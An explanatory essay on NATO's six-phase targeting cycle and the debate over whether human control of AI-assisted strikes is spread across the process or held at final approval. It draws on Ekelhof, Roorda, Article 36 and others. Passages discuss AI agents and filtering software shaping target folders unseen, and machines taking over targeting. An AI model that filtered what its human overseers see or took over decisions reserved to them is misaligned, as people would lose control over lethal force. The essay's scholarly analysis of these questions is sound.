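# Human Control in Military Targeting: Spread Across the Process or Held at Final Approval

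## How a target moves from political guidance to a strike

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it and judge the result. In NATO, analysts, lawyers, planners and commanders all examine a possible target before anyone fires at it. Artificial intelligence can now do much of the work in the middle of that process. The question is whether humans still control an attack that machines have prepared and a person approves at the end.

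NATO's publicly available *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), or AJP-3.9, sets out a six-phase targeting cycle that runs from a commander's objectives to a strike, then to an assessment of its effects, and back to the start. NATO issued this version, Edition B, in November 2021 to replace *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2016). Public listings indicate that it is still in force. The British government's page for *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017), last updated in November 2021, offers Edition B, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec marks the 2021 text as active and most current.

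Some of the best-known scholarship uses earlier editions of NATO's targeting doctrine. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) draws on the 2016 edition and on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, while *NATO's Targeting Process* (Roorda 2015) uses the 2008 edition. The six phases have hardly changed since, but NATO has moved some of the work between them and renamed one of the checks. Targeting on a given day also may not follow the doctrine step by step. Ekelhof notes that the phases overlap, run in both directions and sometimes finish together. The United States also reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in NATO operations, as stated at the front of the 2021 edition.

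### Political guidance and the commander's intent

One possible target is a walled military compound that houses an opposing brigade's headquarters and fuel, across the road from a clinic. The targeting cycle that could lead to a strike on it starts after the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, has decided on a military operation. The Council approves target sets, which are broad categories such as air defence forces, electric power, or ground forces and facilities. It also sets how much collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and civilian objects) the operation may cause and approves the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how troops may use force.

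At this level the compound is one of many unnamed sites that fall under ground forces and facilities. But Ekelhof points out that the choice of targets has already begun, because a commander who wants to attack something outside the approved sets must go back to the Council for permission.

In the first phase, commander's intent, the joint force commander turns the political guidance into military objectives. This officer runs the campaign and is called "Commander Joint Task Force" in the 2021 text. Suppose the objective is to stop the opposing brigade from coordinating an advance. The staff match that objective to the approved target sets, decide what effect they need, and choose how they will later measure success. This work produces the targeting annex to the operation plan, which records who may approve attacks, what evidence counts as positive identification of a target, how the staff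 must estimate collateral damage, and what level of expected casualties triggers a notification.

Vague objectives cause trouble in every later phase. Ekelhof cites a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in daily detail can end up doing "blind target servicing", striking one target after another without a strategy.

### Target development

The second phase, target development, turns a broad set into specific targets with known locations. It needs more time, more people and more levels of command than most other phases of the cycle. Intelligence staff do most of this work, and Ekelhof estimates that they do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting as a whole. Both Ekelhof and the 2016 edition divide the phase into five parts: analysis, vetting, validation, nomination and prioritisation.

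Analysts study the enemy's system as a whole before they examine single sites. They look at how the brigade commands and supplies its units, and which link, if broken, would produce the effect the commander wants. A compound therefore matters mainly for its relation to other targets. Destroying the headquarters may achieve little if a reserve command post can take over within the hour. Ekelhof's own example is an oil refinery, where a bomb on the wrong point could start a large fire, endanger the population and damage the plant beyond repair. A non-lethal attack on the refinery would require a refinery expert and specialists in non-lethal targeting, who are rare in NATO.

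Such analysis can take many months, and governments are wary of doing it on countries they are not in conflict with. Ekelhof warns that an alliance in that position could use up its prepared targets within days or weeks of a war's outbreak and would then mostly react to events. By 2021 NATO had set up a Centralised Targeting Capacity at Molesworth in England, which prepares target material before any crisis.

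The 2021 edition describes three stages of work on an individual site. In basic development, analysts record what the compound is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. In intermediate development, they finish describing its function and assess how its loss would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. Advanced development, which belongs mostly to the next phase, adds the precise coordinates and weapons data needed for an attack. Analysts collect the material in an electronic target folder.

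Vetting checks that the intelligence behind a target is correct and that the target does what analysts believe it does. For the compound, intelligence officers would ask whether the brigade staff still work there or have moved out and left the buildings to displaced families. Ekelhof stresses that a failure to vet could lead to inadvertent attacks and breaches of the law of armed conflict. In 2021 NATO removed nearly all references to vetting from its doctrine on the ground that vetting is a national responsibility, though the word "vetted" remains in the passage on target lists. The current edition instead uses the term "quality control" for a review in which intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the target intelligence, coordinated at least one level of command above the joint force. Member states may also run their own check before they nominate a target. The function therefore survives,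 but the joint force commander's own staff do less of it than the older literature implies.

Validation is the check that a vetted target serves the commander's objectives and complies with law, policy and the rules of engagement, since a correctly identified site may still be the wrong one to attack. Operations staff lead the process, and a Target Validation Board makes the decision. The joint force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. According to Ekelhof, they ask questions such as whether the attack would bring the campaign closer to its end state, whether the site is politically or culturally sensitive, what harm might come to civilians, and what would follow if nobody attacked the site. Validation also covers the credibility of the sources, so it partly repeats the vetting.

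After the board's decision, the staff move the compound from the list of candidates to the joint target list, which holds validated targets that the commander has not yet approved for attack. If there is a reason to hold back (perhaps NATO intercepts the headquarters' radio traffic and would lose the source), the compound goes on the restricted target list, and only the authority that imposed the restriction can lift it. The clinic across the road belongs on the no-strike list, which covers objects that law or policy protects. Listing a target does not settle whether an attack would be lawful. NATO requires a legal assessment before any engagement, and in the 2016 edition a target on the joint list still lacked its final legal clearance.

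At the nomination stage, one of the components (NATO's term for the land, air, maritime and special operations commands) proposes the compound for attack because the strike would serve its own plans or the commander's. Other components also nominate targets, and weapons and surveillance are scarce, so the staff must rank the nominations.

A Joint Targeting Working Group prepares the material for the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. Staff from several commands review each target more than once at this stage, but the group cannot approve anything. In the 2021 edition, before reaching the board, the material also passes through another working group that coordinates the choice of weapons and other means. The board includes the commander or a deputy, representatives of the components and of the nations involved, and legal, political and other advisers. In Ekelhof's account, officers such as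 the chief targeteer and the legal adviser brief the commander, who approves a target, rejects it, or suspends it because the intelligence is insufficient. The approved targets make up the joint prioritised target list, which shows the component responsible for each.

In the 2016 edition, as in Ekelhof's account, that prioritised list is the main product of target development. In NATO's current edition, target development ends with the validated lists, capabilities analysis produces a draft of the prioritised list, and the commander approves it in the next phase. Staff therefore now rank targets after studying the available weapons and the likely harm to civilians, rather than before.

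### Weapons, collateral damage and the commander's decision

In the third phase, capabilities analysis, planners match the target to a means of attack. They work out which weapon, and how much of it, would produce the desired effect, a calculation called weaponeering. They may conclude that the compound needs large bombs, or that jamming the headquarters' communications would be enough.

Alongside them, certified analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the unintended harm the attack may do to civilians and civilian objects. They start from the compound's position and its distance from the clinic, then vary the weapon, method and hour of the attack to see how much this reduces the expected harm. NATO has no method of its own and uses the American one, and the states that own the weapons keep much of the technical data on them. The estimate is a probability, and NATO treats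 it as an aid to the commander, who must still judge proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. According to Roorda, a weapon is ruled out at this stage if it cannot achieve the effect or if using it against this target would break a legal or operational rule.

In the fourth phase, commander's decision and assignment, the joint force commander approves the prioritised list and assigns each target to a component. In this example, the compound goes to the air component, which receives its own prioritised target list. If planners cannot remove the risk to the clinic, they brief the commander on the choice of weapon, and the commander can cancel the engagement. If the estimated harm exceeds the level that the Council has delegated, the decision goes up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, NATO's senior operational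 commander, or to the Council itself. A state whose aircraft would carry out the strike can also refuse to take part. According to Roorda, because means are scarce, staff quite often choose targets to suit the available weapons instead of choosing the target first.

### Execution and assessment

The fifth phase, mission planning and execution, is largely the component's responsibility. The air planners repeat the first four phases on a smaller scale, re-examining the goal, gathering fresh intelligence and refining the target. According to Roorda, they may consider civilians' daily movements, the direction of attack and how a munition's fragments spread, among other factors. Their work ends in an order, which for aircraft is the air tasking order. Intelligence staff review the original assessments throughout, and if these no longer hold, the 2016 edition of NATO's doctrine requires commanders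 to revisit the decision to attack.

Execution commonly follows six steps, which Ekelhof lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Both NATO editions add a seventh, "exploit", after "engage". For a fixed site such as the headquarters, finding means little more than confirming that it is still in use. To fix it, specialists measure its exact coordinates and make a first estimate of the risk. During tracking, surveillance crews continuously watch who enters and leaves, maintain positive identification, and learn when civilians are near. In the "target" step, the staff confirm that the attack meets the rules of engagement and the limits on collateral damage, choose the final mix of forces, and obtain approval to engage. The aircraft then attacks while others monitor the strike. Exploiting the strike means using any opening it creates, and a quick assessment shows whether a second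 attack is necessary.

The sixth phase, assessment, takes longer. Analysts first assess the physical damage to the compound, then whether the headquarters can still function, and finally how its loss has affected the brigade's overall command system. They also record the actual collateral damage. They report the results to the commander and recommend either striking again or removing the compound from the list. The results also shape the objectives of the next cycle. Harm to civilians may be harder to see from the air than a crater, and Ekelhof notes that investigators may need access on the ground to find it.

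### When there is no time for the full cycle

The compound is a case of deliberate targeting. NATO knew of it early enough to take it through the full planned cycle, and the commander can schedule the strike for a set time or hold it on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that the staff find or select too late for that cycle, normally within the current 24 hours of operations. If a mobile missile launcher drives out of the compound at night, analysts may have a partial folder on it, or nothing. A small team in an operations centre must still identify it, establish that it is a lawful target, estimate the collateral damage and approve the attack, all while the launcher remains in view.

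The team can work at that speed because commanders have already answered many of the questions. For time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class, the joint force commander issues a matrix. NATO's sample matrix lists each type of target with its priority, the desired effect, the applicable rule of engagement, the authorised level of collateral damage and the officer who may approve the attack. A loaded ballistic missile launcher takes priority over all planned targets, and the joint force commander may approve the attack. A component commander may approve an attack on a dangerous anti-aircraft missile system, but an attack on the enemy's political leadership needs the Supreme Allied Commander's approval. NATO accepts that attacks on time-sensitive targets can carry more risk than planned attacks.

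The two methods mix in practice. An on-call target is planned deliberately but normally struck dynamically. Both methods differ from self-defence and from combat engagement, in which troops already in a fight act at once under the rules of engagement. Roorda distinguishes the two methods from combat engagement by approval, since even a hurried dynamic strike needs the consent of an officer with the authority to give it, whereas troops in combat engagement do not seek consent for each attack.

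### List approval, final approval and weapon release

Three human decisions about the compound are easy to mistake for one. Suppose the joint force commander approves the target list on Monday, the air component commander approves the attack on Wednesday, and a pilot releases the bomb an hour later.

The joint prioritised target list that the commander approves on Monday is, by NATO's definition, a formal order to the components to engage the targets on it. But the commander approves the whole list at once, based on that day's facts, and by Wednesday the brigade staff may have left.

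Wednesday's decision is final approval, the last human authorisation before an attack, and the officer who gives it is the approver. NATO calls the power to give this approval "target engagement authority". Superiors delegate it within limits that depend on the kind of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage, so the approver may be a general in one case and a fairly junior officer in another. NATO uses "final approval" both for the commander's approval of the prioritised targets in the fourth phase and for the approval to engage, given in the "target" step of execution. When people argue about a human who approves each attack, they mean the later one. For a planned strike, Roorda places it in the fifth phase, when a commander approves the mission, including the use of a particular weapon against a particular target.

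Release, the physical act, can come very soon after final approval. In close air support, where aircraft attack near friendly troops, a commander may delegate the engagement authority to a controller, who clears the pilot to release, but the commander remains responsible for the weapon. Roorda argues that release only roughly marks a more important moment, after which no human can influence the violent effect. For a sniper, the two moments coincide. If operators can reprogramme a cruise missile in flight, they can still influence the effect after launch. If a platform searches an area for tanks and fires on those it detects, humans lose that influence when they launch the platform, before it releases any munition.

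### Human control, decision support and agents

Meaningful human control is a contested standard requiring that humans have more than nominal control over the use of force. Ekelhof reports that most states accept that some human control is necessary, but that there is no agreement on whether it should apply to the weapon, its critical functions (such as selecting targets), or each attack. Advocates of distributed control would look instead to the people who act at many points in the targeting cycle. Roorda doubts that the phrase "meaningful human control" adds anything to existing law and sound procedure.

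A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a military decision but does not itself release a weapon. Such software is older than today's AI. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates the effectiveness of most non-nuclear weapons, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. People who rely on such software can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them question it.

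An agent is a program built on a language model, which is AI that processes and produces text. It pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and data, without a human instruction for each step. With an older tool, an analyst runs one calculation, looks at the answer and decides what to do next. An agent asked to prepare a folder on the compound could search the databases, compare the images, draft the description and run the damage estimate before any analyst saw the result. The agent is also a decision-support system, as long as a person decides on the attack and the agent cannot release a weapon.

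## The case that human control is spread across the whole process

Advocates of distributed control developed the idea in a debate about weapons, years before an agent could prepare a target folder. In 2014 governments began holding expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Critics warned that such weapons would leave humans "out of the loop". Roorda replied in 2015 that this was true only if the loop was defined very narrowly.

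### Why an autonomous weapon may still be under human control

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks. According to Roorda, it governs the effects of an attack and does not require a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh proportionality by itself, contrary to what many critics of autonomous weapons inferred. An armed force can keep those effects lawful either through the weapon's own abilities or through people's choice of where, when and against what to use it. On this reasoning, a weapon that can recognise little besides tanks might be lawful in open desert but not in a town full of lorries.

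People make those choices, and they spend most of the targeting cycle on them. During capabilities analysis, planners consider an autonomous weapon as one option among several, and they can reject it like any other.

Planning leads up to what Roorda calls the central decision, the last one by which a human can influence the violent effect. The person making it must be convinced that the effects will be lawful. This depends on knowing the present situation, how it could change before the weapon takes effect, how the weapon will behave, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the operational and legal requirements are. A commander who is not convinced should cancel the attack or postpone it for more planning. Planners can then narrow the class of targets, shrink the area, shorten the time between decision and effect, collect more intelligence, set up a perimeter or give a warning.

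Roorda concludes that humans control an autonomous weapon even when it picks out the individual tank. A state may lawfully use one in many situations, provided that it follows steps like NATO's and that humans continue to make the critical decisions. Roorda adds that commanders may, paradoxically, put tighter limits on a sophisticated weapon than on a crude one, because they understand less well how the sophisticated one will react.

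Roorda concedes in a footnote that humans would lose control if machines took over the entire targeting process, from formulating goals to deciding when and where to launch. In 2015 he found that idea very disturbing but very unrealistic, since he saw no compelling reason for a state to build weapons it could not control. The footnote covers only a complete takeover, not the use of an agent to check intelligence or estimate collateral damage for a commander who still sets the goals and approves the strike. Roorda's argument relies on humans doing the planning, but he does not specify how much of it they could hand to machines before his conclusion fails.

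### The narrow loop and the wider loop

That year, two Dutch advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee on international law, gave policy advice based on much the same reasoning. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), answered questions from the Dutch ministers of foreign affairs and defence. It drew on Roorda's account of the targeting process and named the two things people meant by "the loop". The narrow loop is what a weapon does after activation, when it selects and attacks a specific target, and the wider loop is the whole targeting process.

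The Israeli Harpy, for example, is an armed drone that flies a search pattern over an area and attacks enemy radars that match its programmed criteria. Its operators do not know which radar it will hit and cannot call off the attack, so they are outside the narrow loop. But people chose radars as the type of target, set the search area and duration, and decided to launch. The Advisory Council on International Affairs therefore argues that the weapon makes no decisions and only applies human rules to the signals from its sensors.

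Part of this conclusion follows from the two bodies' definition of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets "following a human decision to deploy the weapon". They put a weapon that also performed the earlier steps in a separate class, "fully autonomous", and opposed the use of any weapon over which humans no longer had meaningful control.

The two bodies also hold that human involvement somewhere in the process is not enough. An operator who presses a button when it lights up, with no other information, does not exercise meaningful human control. Such control requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the attack lawful. It also requires realistic testing of the weapon and proper training of its users. The people making the decisions need not collect the information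 themselves. The Advisory Council on International Affairs notes that a pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft often cannot see the aircraft and relies on instruments. In 2015, sensors and computers already supplied much of what commanders knew, and the two bodies accepted that decisions based on such information could be informed.

In their view, the decision to use force comes earlier with autonomous weapons. A rifleman decides just before firing, whereas the commander who deploys a Harpy has decided before anyone knows which radar it will find. The two bodies saw no gap in accountability, because the commander and the soldier who activates the weapon are accountable for that earlier decision. They also saw no need for new law. They advised against a moratorium, partly because only five states supported a moratorium or a ban and partly because much of the technology also has civilian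 uses. They wanted participants in the CCW talks to read "the loop" as the entire targeting process. In March 2016 the Dutch government responded that deploying autonomous weapons requires meaningful human control, a statement that Ekelhof quotes as one of the few national policies on the subject.

The Advisory Council on International Affairs based its advice on a forecast that autonomous weapons would remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years, and probably for some decades. The ten years ended in October 2025. The council said people might later lose that control if weapons learned and rewrote their own rules, if computers took over some or all of command and control, or if the systems became too complex. It recommended that the government review the report's relevance after five years.

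### A bomb on a target the pilot cannot see

Roorda and the Dutch bodies defended a kind of weapon that was still rare, whereas Ekelhof looked for human control in a routine mission with a crewed aircraft. *Autonomous weapons*, her 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes the mission and gives her own views, not the ICRC's. An F-16 has to strike a military compound at night, in heavy rain, with cloud hiding the ground. It carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to set coordinates with the help of GPS. The expected collateral damage is low as long as the planned precautions are in place.

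Before take-off the pilot receives and studies a target package that others have prepared. It contains a description of the compound, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, the recommended weapons, the desired point of impact and the weather forecast.

The pilot then follows the steps of execution. To "find" the target, the pilot flies towards coordinates already in the system until the aircraft is within the weapon's range. To "fix" it, a crew would normally point its sensors at the site and confirm what is there. In this weather, the pilot typically does not confirm the target visually and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bomb's guidance and the validation done earlier. Tracking the target is a formality because a compound does not move.

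By the "target" step, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already considered the law and the danger to civilians, and the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's impact angle, course and speed. When the risk of collateral damage is low, commanders often allow the pilot to strike without asking for approval in flight, so the last real review of the attack may take place before take-off.

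The bomb's computer then indicates the best moment for release, and the pilot presses the switch, which aircrews call "pickling". The bomb guides itself to the target. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report little more than that it hit. The ICRC post stresses that the pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any point in the mission. The pilot's belief that the strike is lawful depends largely on trust in superiors, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance.

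Whether this pilot has meaningful human control is debatable. Article 36, a British campaign group that did much to spread the term, holds that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of what is happening, does not exercise substantive control. But the pilot knows from the briefing what the target is and what the bomb will do to it. Ekelhof calls such discussions tempting but suspects they start from the wrong question.

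Ekelhof argues that when states at the CCW say they want to *maintain* human control, they presuppose that crewed missions already have it. Yet this ordinary mission may fail a test based on what the operator knows and judges at the moment of release. In her view, such a test covers only the relation between an operator and a weapon while the weapon is in use, so it leaves out the work of the people who selected the compound, checked the intelligence, estimated the harm, chose the bomb and set the limits. She would ask instead how the military organisation as a whole can ensure control over critical targeting decisions, and she proposes the term "distributed control" for this.

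A sceptic could accept every fact in the example and still conclude that the mission lacks meaningful control and that armed forces have tolerated this for years. Ekelhof's conclusion also depends on the premise that existing practice is broadly acceptable. That is plausible for this strike, since the target is fixed and military, the danger to civilians is low, and several people had time to examine the target. It is less plausible for some of the dynamic missions she mentions in the same post, where pilots receive so little information that they may not know what type of target they are attacking or why.

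The example also applies more to the pilot than to the approver, who may need to know the case for the strike even if the pilot does not. A pilot in cloud has little chance to examine that case, but a commander who gives final approval on the ground can open the target folder, question the analyst and the legal adviser, and refuse.

### Selecting the target before the weapon

Participants in the debate over autonomous weapons call selecting and attacking targets "critical functions", and they usually mean functions that a weapon performs. A drone performs one when it scans an area and picks out a radar. Ekelhof argues that this view misplaces selection, because in NATO's process a site becomes a target mainly during target development. That stage need not involve a weapon, and the staff may later choose a non-lethal means. She therefore wants the debate to shift from autonomous weapons to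 autonomous *targeting*.

The ICRC post states that nobody considers the weapon while targets are being developed and approved at the operational level. This claim holds well for analysis, vetting and validation, but less well for the final ranking of targets. In Ekelhof's longer article, the prioritised list produced by target development already includes the proposed means of attack, and Roorda observed that scarce weapons sometimes determine which targets staff choose.

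If selection happens mainly in target development, intelligence staff hold much of the control over it. An intelligence operations specialist at the Pentagon said in a May 2017 interview that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. The figure comes only from that interview and is best read as one insider's impression. Ekelhof repeats it without vouching for it, and writes that intelligence is vital and often decisive whether or not the percentages are accurate. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, identifies three points at which a lawful decision relies on intelligence: establishing that the target is a military objective, judging proportionality, and taking effective precautions.

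Most of Ekelhof's material describes who does what and offers little evidence on whether the earlier steps affect how many civilians die. The exception is a report by Larry Lewis for the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Lewis found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire engagement process, including planning and training, and not simply on the aircraft. He reported that a failure to deal with the other factors in targeting had increased the risk to civilians, even though drones have some features that should reduce it. Ekelhof cites this as a lesson for new software. It supports her view that errors can start well before a weapon is released, though Lewis did not compare early checks with a stricter final approval.

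### How much the evidence covers

NATO writes that its doctrine "requires judgment in application", so Ekelhof studied how people apply it. Besides the interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, she took part in targeting courses and wargames, observed simulations and exercises, and attended conferences. The practitioners came from several countries and included targeteers, weapons specialists, intelligence officers, planners, legal advisers and commanders. Most of the detail in the F-16 example comes from such interviews because, according to the ICRC post, little has been written about what aircrews do.

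This gave her access that few civilian scholars have, but it also made her results harder for outsiders to check. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research, the defence ministry cleared the article for publication, and the interviewees remain anonymous. Practitioners were also describing their own profession, and the fieldwork Ekelhof lists includes only exercises and simulations, not live strikes.

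The three Dutch sources are also less independent of one another than they look. Roorda thanks Ekelhof and the lawyer Terry Gill for comments on the chapter. Gill sat on the committee that wrote the 2015 advisory report, and Ekelhof attended its meetings as an observer.

The argument is also limited in scope, and Ekelhof states most of the limits herself. It describes a Western process, relies mainly on American examples, and leaves out China and Russia because she lacked reliable sources. It deals mainly with deliberate targeting, though she thinks it largely applies to dynamic targeting too. She sets aside the separate problems that autonomous technology raises in dynamic targeting, and she excludes self-defence. The evidence is therefore strongest for planned strikes by well-staffed Western forces with time to check.

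Her later work widened the claim somewhat. In 2019 she published a doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, and a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*. The article again concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) then turned the argument into a large diagram for diplomats in *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force*, written at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The diagram shows the use of force as an iceberg, with the political decision to intervene at the bottom, the decisions of strategic, operational and tactical commanders above it, and only the deployment of a weapon above the water. Each decision has its military meaning on one side and the relevant law on the other.

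The diagram covers both deliberate and dynamic targeting, but not self-defence or combat engagement. According to the text published on Digital Watch, the diagram's terms come partly from Western doctrine, but its concepts apply to military decision-making more broadly. The diagram is a simplified overview and offers no new evidence that other armed forces work this way.

Others have since extended the idea. *Lawfully using autonomous weapon technologies* stays close to Roorda and considers how field commanders can use existing targeting procedures to keep autonomous weapons within the law. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes a strike by an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. Like Ekelhof, it treats the operator's control as the wrong thing to ask about. It extends the question to the weapon's designers and the campaign planner who authorised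 its use in that environment.

### From how armed forces work to how to judge them

This literature conflates two claims. The descriptive claim is that many people, at many points, make decisions that shape an attack. Doctrine and interviews support this well, at least for planned NATO strikes, and an opponent of distributed control can accept it. The normative claim is that anyone assessing whether humans control an attack should judge the whole process. This does not follow from the descriptive claim alone, because an air force could spread a decision over forty people so that each relied on the one before and none could stop a bad strike.

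Ekelhof gives reasons for the normative claim. An abstract standard that ignores how armed forces operate gives them little guidance, and a narrow one focuses regulators on the weapon and lets them overlook target development. She also fears that states might weaken existing law by adopting a new rule based on a misunderstanding of targeting. These are good reasons to examine the whole process, but they do not show that control somewhere in it is sufficient, and she mostly stops short of that conclusion. The ICRC post presents distributed control as an analytical approach and keeps a role for meaningful human control as the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In a note to the longer article, Ekelhof also separates the question of how AI can improve targeting from that of what is ethically acceptable.

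The Dutch bodies went further and made the wider loop the basis for judging meaningful human control. The Advisory Council on International Affairs expected no serious ethical problems as long as humans had such control when deploying the weapons. The main alternative is to require human control over each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute this demand to Article 36 in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

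Spreading decisions across the process gives people several chances to catch a mistake, but Ekelhof acknowledges that it also has drawbacks. It brings together staff with different languages, training and habits, who make mistakes of their own. If new technology shifts tasks between them and nobody has thought through the consequences, it may become unclear who is accountable.

### Software that shapes what people see

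Roorda and Ekelhof agree that planning matters. Roorda holds that all the earlier work culminates in one essential human decision, whose quality determines whether the attack is lawful. Ekelhof, however, criticises the assumption that there is one ultimate decision, since in practice many people hold some discretion. On this point, Roorda is closer than Ekelhof to those who put most weight on the final human judgement.

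They also use the process for different purposes. Roorda uses it to show that people can lawfully use a weapon that selects its own targets, while Ekelhof uses it to find places where people could lose control even though no weapon acts on its own.

Her warning arose from the work of American intelligence staff at the time. Drones produced far more video than people could watch. Each live feed needed at least three technicians. Analysts spent about 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets, and only 10 to 15 per cent of the data was processed. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, whose first task was to automate some of this work in the campaign against Islamic State. The general in charge, Jack Shanahan, saw the analysis of whole target systems as a possible next step. Ekelhof expected real benefits, including finding connections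 that human analysts would miss.

But the same software could influence a strike long before final approval. Suppose a program sorts the video of the compound from the first section, showing an analyst some clips and leaving out the rest. It may also label a figure in one of them "combatant". The analyst builds the target folder from those clips, and the board and the commander then judge the folder. Each of them can still say no, but they cannot consider a clip of families moving in if the program never showed it to anyone. Ekelhof describes humans and machines as links in a long chain, in which a decision at one link limits the control of those further down. She argues that software that determines what people see can be as influential as software directly linked to the release of a weapon, and potentially more so. Automation bias could make this worse, as could its opposite, a general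 mistrust of the system. A program that recommended specific targets would have even more influence, even if a human still approved or rejected each one.

This matters for Roorda's central decision because the decision-maker must know, among other things, how accurate the intelligence is. Roorda does not examine what happens when a machine has filtered that intelligence. The two positions are compatible if the approver can find out how reliable the filtering was. If the approver cannot, the attack should wait by Roorda's own test.

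So if much of the control over an attack lies in the intermediate work, an armed force that hands this work to an agent gives up some of that control, unless people supervise the agent closely enough to make up for the loss. Someone who believed that all the control lay in final approval would have less reason to worry about who prepared the folder. Ekelhof's definition in the ICRC post leaves some room for machines to hold a share of the control, since it describes control as spread across individuals "(and sometimes technologies)". If they can, an agent could take over several steps and control would still be distributed. But some of it would no longer be human control, which the states at the CCW said they wanted to keep.

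Ekelhof thought a loss of control could be avoided. Better information could give commanders more control than before, and automation tends to change human jobs more than it removes them. She cited an estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for a day can take up to 168 people. The outcome would depend on whether armed forces built a framework that let people keep exercising control alongside the software. According to Ekelhof, no state had done so comprehensively as of 2018, and she warned that governments might drop their self-imposed limits in a major war if an adversary was willing to take more risk.

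## The case for control at the moment of attack

Two views place human control at the end of the targeting cycle, and people often use the same words for both. The demanding view requires a person to make an informed judgement about each attack shortly before it happens. The minimal view requires only that a commander make the last decision, however little that commander knows about the work behind it. If an approver signs off on the strike on the brigade's compound after looking at a one-page summary for ten seconds, that counts as human control only on the minimal view.

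Campaigners and scholars developed the demanding version out of concern about autonomous weapons. The minimal version has no comparable literature and appears mostly in short statements by officials and officers who defend the use of AI in current wars. Some of them want humans to do more than make the final decision.

### Informed judgement over each attack

Article 36 (2016) explained its standard in a background paper for diplomats at the CCW. It started from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. It also objected to a person pressing a fire button uninformed. Article 36 left states to negotiate how much control is necessary.

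The full phrase is "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and the last three words matter most. UNIDIR observed that others had dropped them, with some referring to control over weapon systems and others to control over critical functions. The Dutch advisers of 2015 could endorse meaningful human control and still place it in the wider loop, which would have been harder if they had endorsed the full phrase.

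Article 36 chose the individual attack as its unit because the law of armed conflict places duties on people, and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge that particular attack. A weapon programmed to fire at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle is not applying the law, and a commander still has to foresee what it will hit. People also cannot make all these judgments at a higher level, because a general might find a whole offensive acceptable on its expected results even though several strikes within it were unlawful.

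An attack can involve several shots at several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart in space or time they may be. Article 36 fears that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until one approval covers, say, a week of strikes across a province. Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes therefore argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that human control is needed at the tactical level. In their view, an order from an operational or strategic commander cannot replace judgement of the individual attack, and a machine may not begin another attack until a person has judged and ordered it.

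Taken literally, that rule fits NATO practice badly, because the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, a strategic commander, approves some individual strikes. The rule works better if it depends on what the officer is judging rather than on rank. The Supreme Allied Commander would then satisfy it when approving an individual strike, but a joint force commander approving a whole list of targets would not.

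The person who judges the attack needs accurate information about the outcome the commander wants (including the harm to avoid), the technology, and the place where it will operate, though Article 36 does not say how much information is enough. The technology must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. The person must also act while the information is still accurate, and have some way to stop a weapon that runs for a long time. Someone must be accountable. In Article 36's view, control weakens as a weapon covers a larger area or runs for longer, although a commander may understand a wide stretch of open sea better than a small piece of land.

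### Three jobs for the human

Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, reach a similar standard by asking what the human is there to do. They give three answers, each based on a different objection to autonomous weapons.

The human must be a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or causing excessive damage. Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. Researchers have deliberately tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would notice at once. These examples are old, but the argument holds even if machines rarely fail, because a weapon that outperformed soldiers on average could still make a disastrous error that a soldier would have caught.

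The human must also be an "accountability attractor", someone whom a court can hold responsible if the attack is a crime. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not occur without that order. On a crowded, changing battlefield, the commander may be unable to tell whether the real situation resembles the one in the plan. If the weapon then does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, the commander can plead ignorance. The programmer, the manufacturer and the official who reviewed the weapon can each say they played only a small part in the decision. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not accept that state compensation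 would fill this gap, because it cannot replace punishing individuals.

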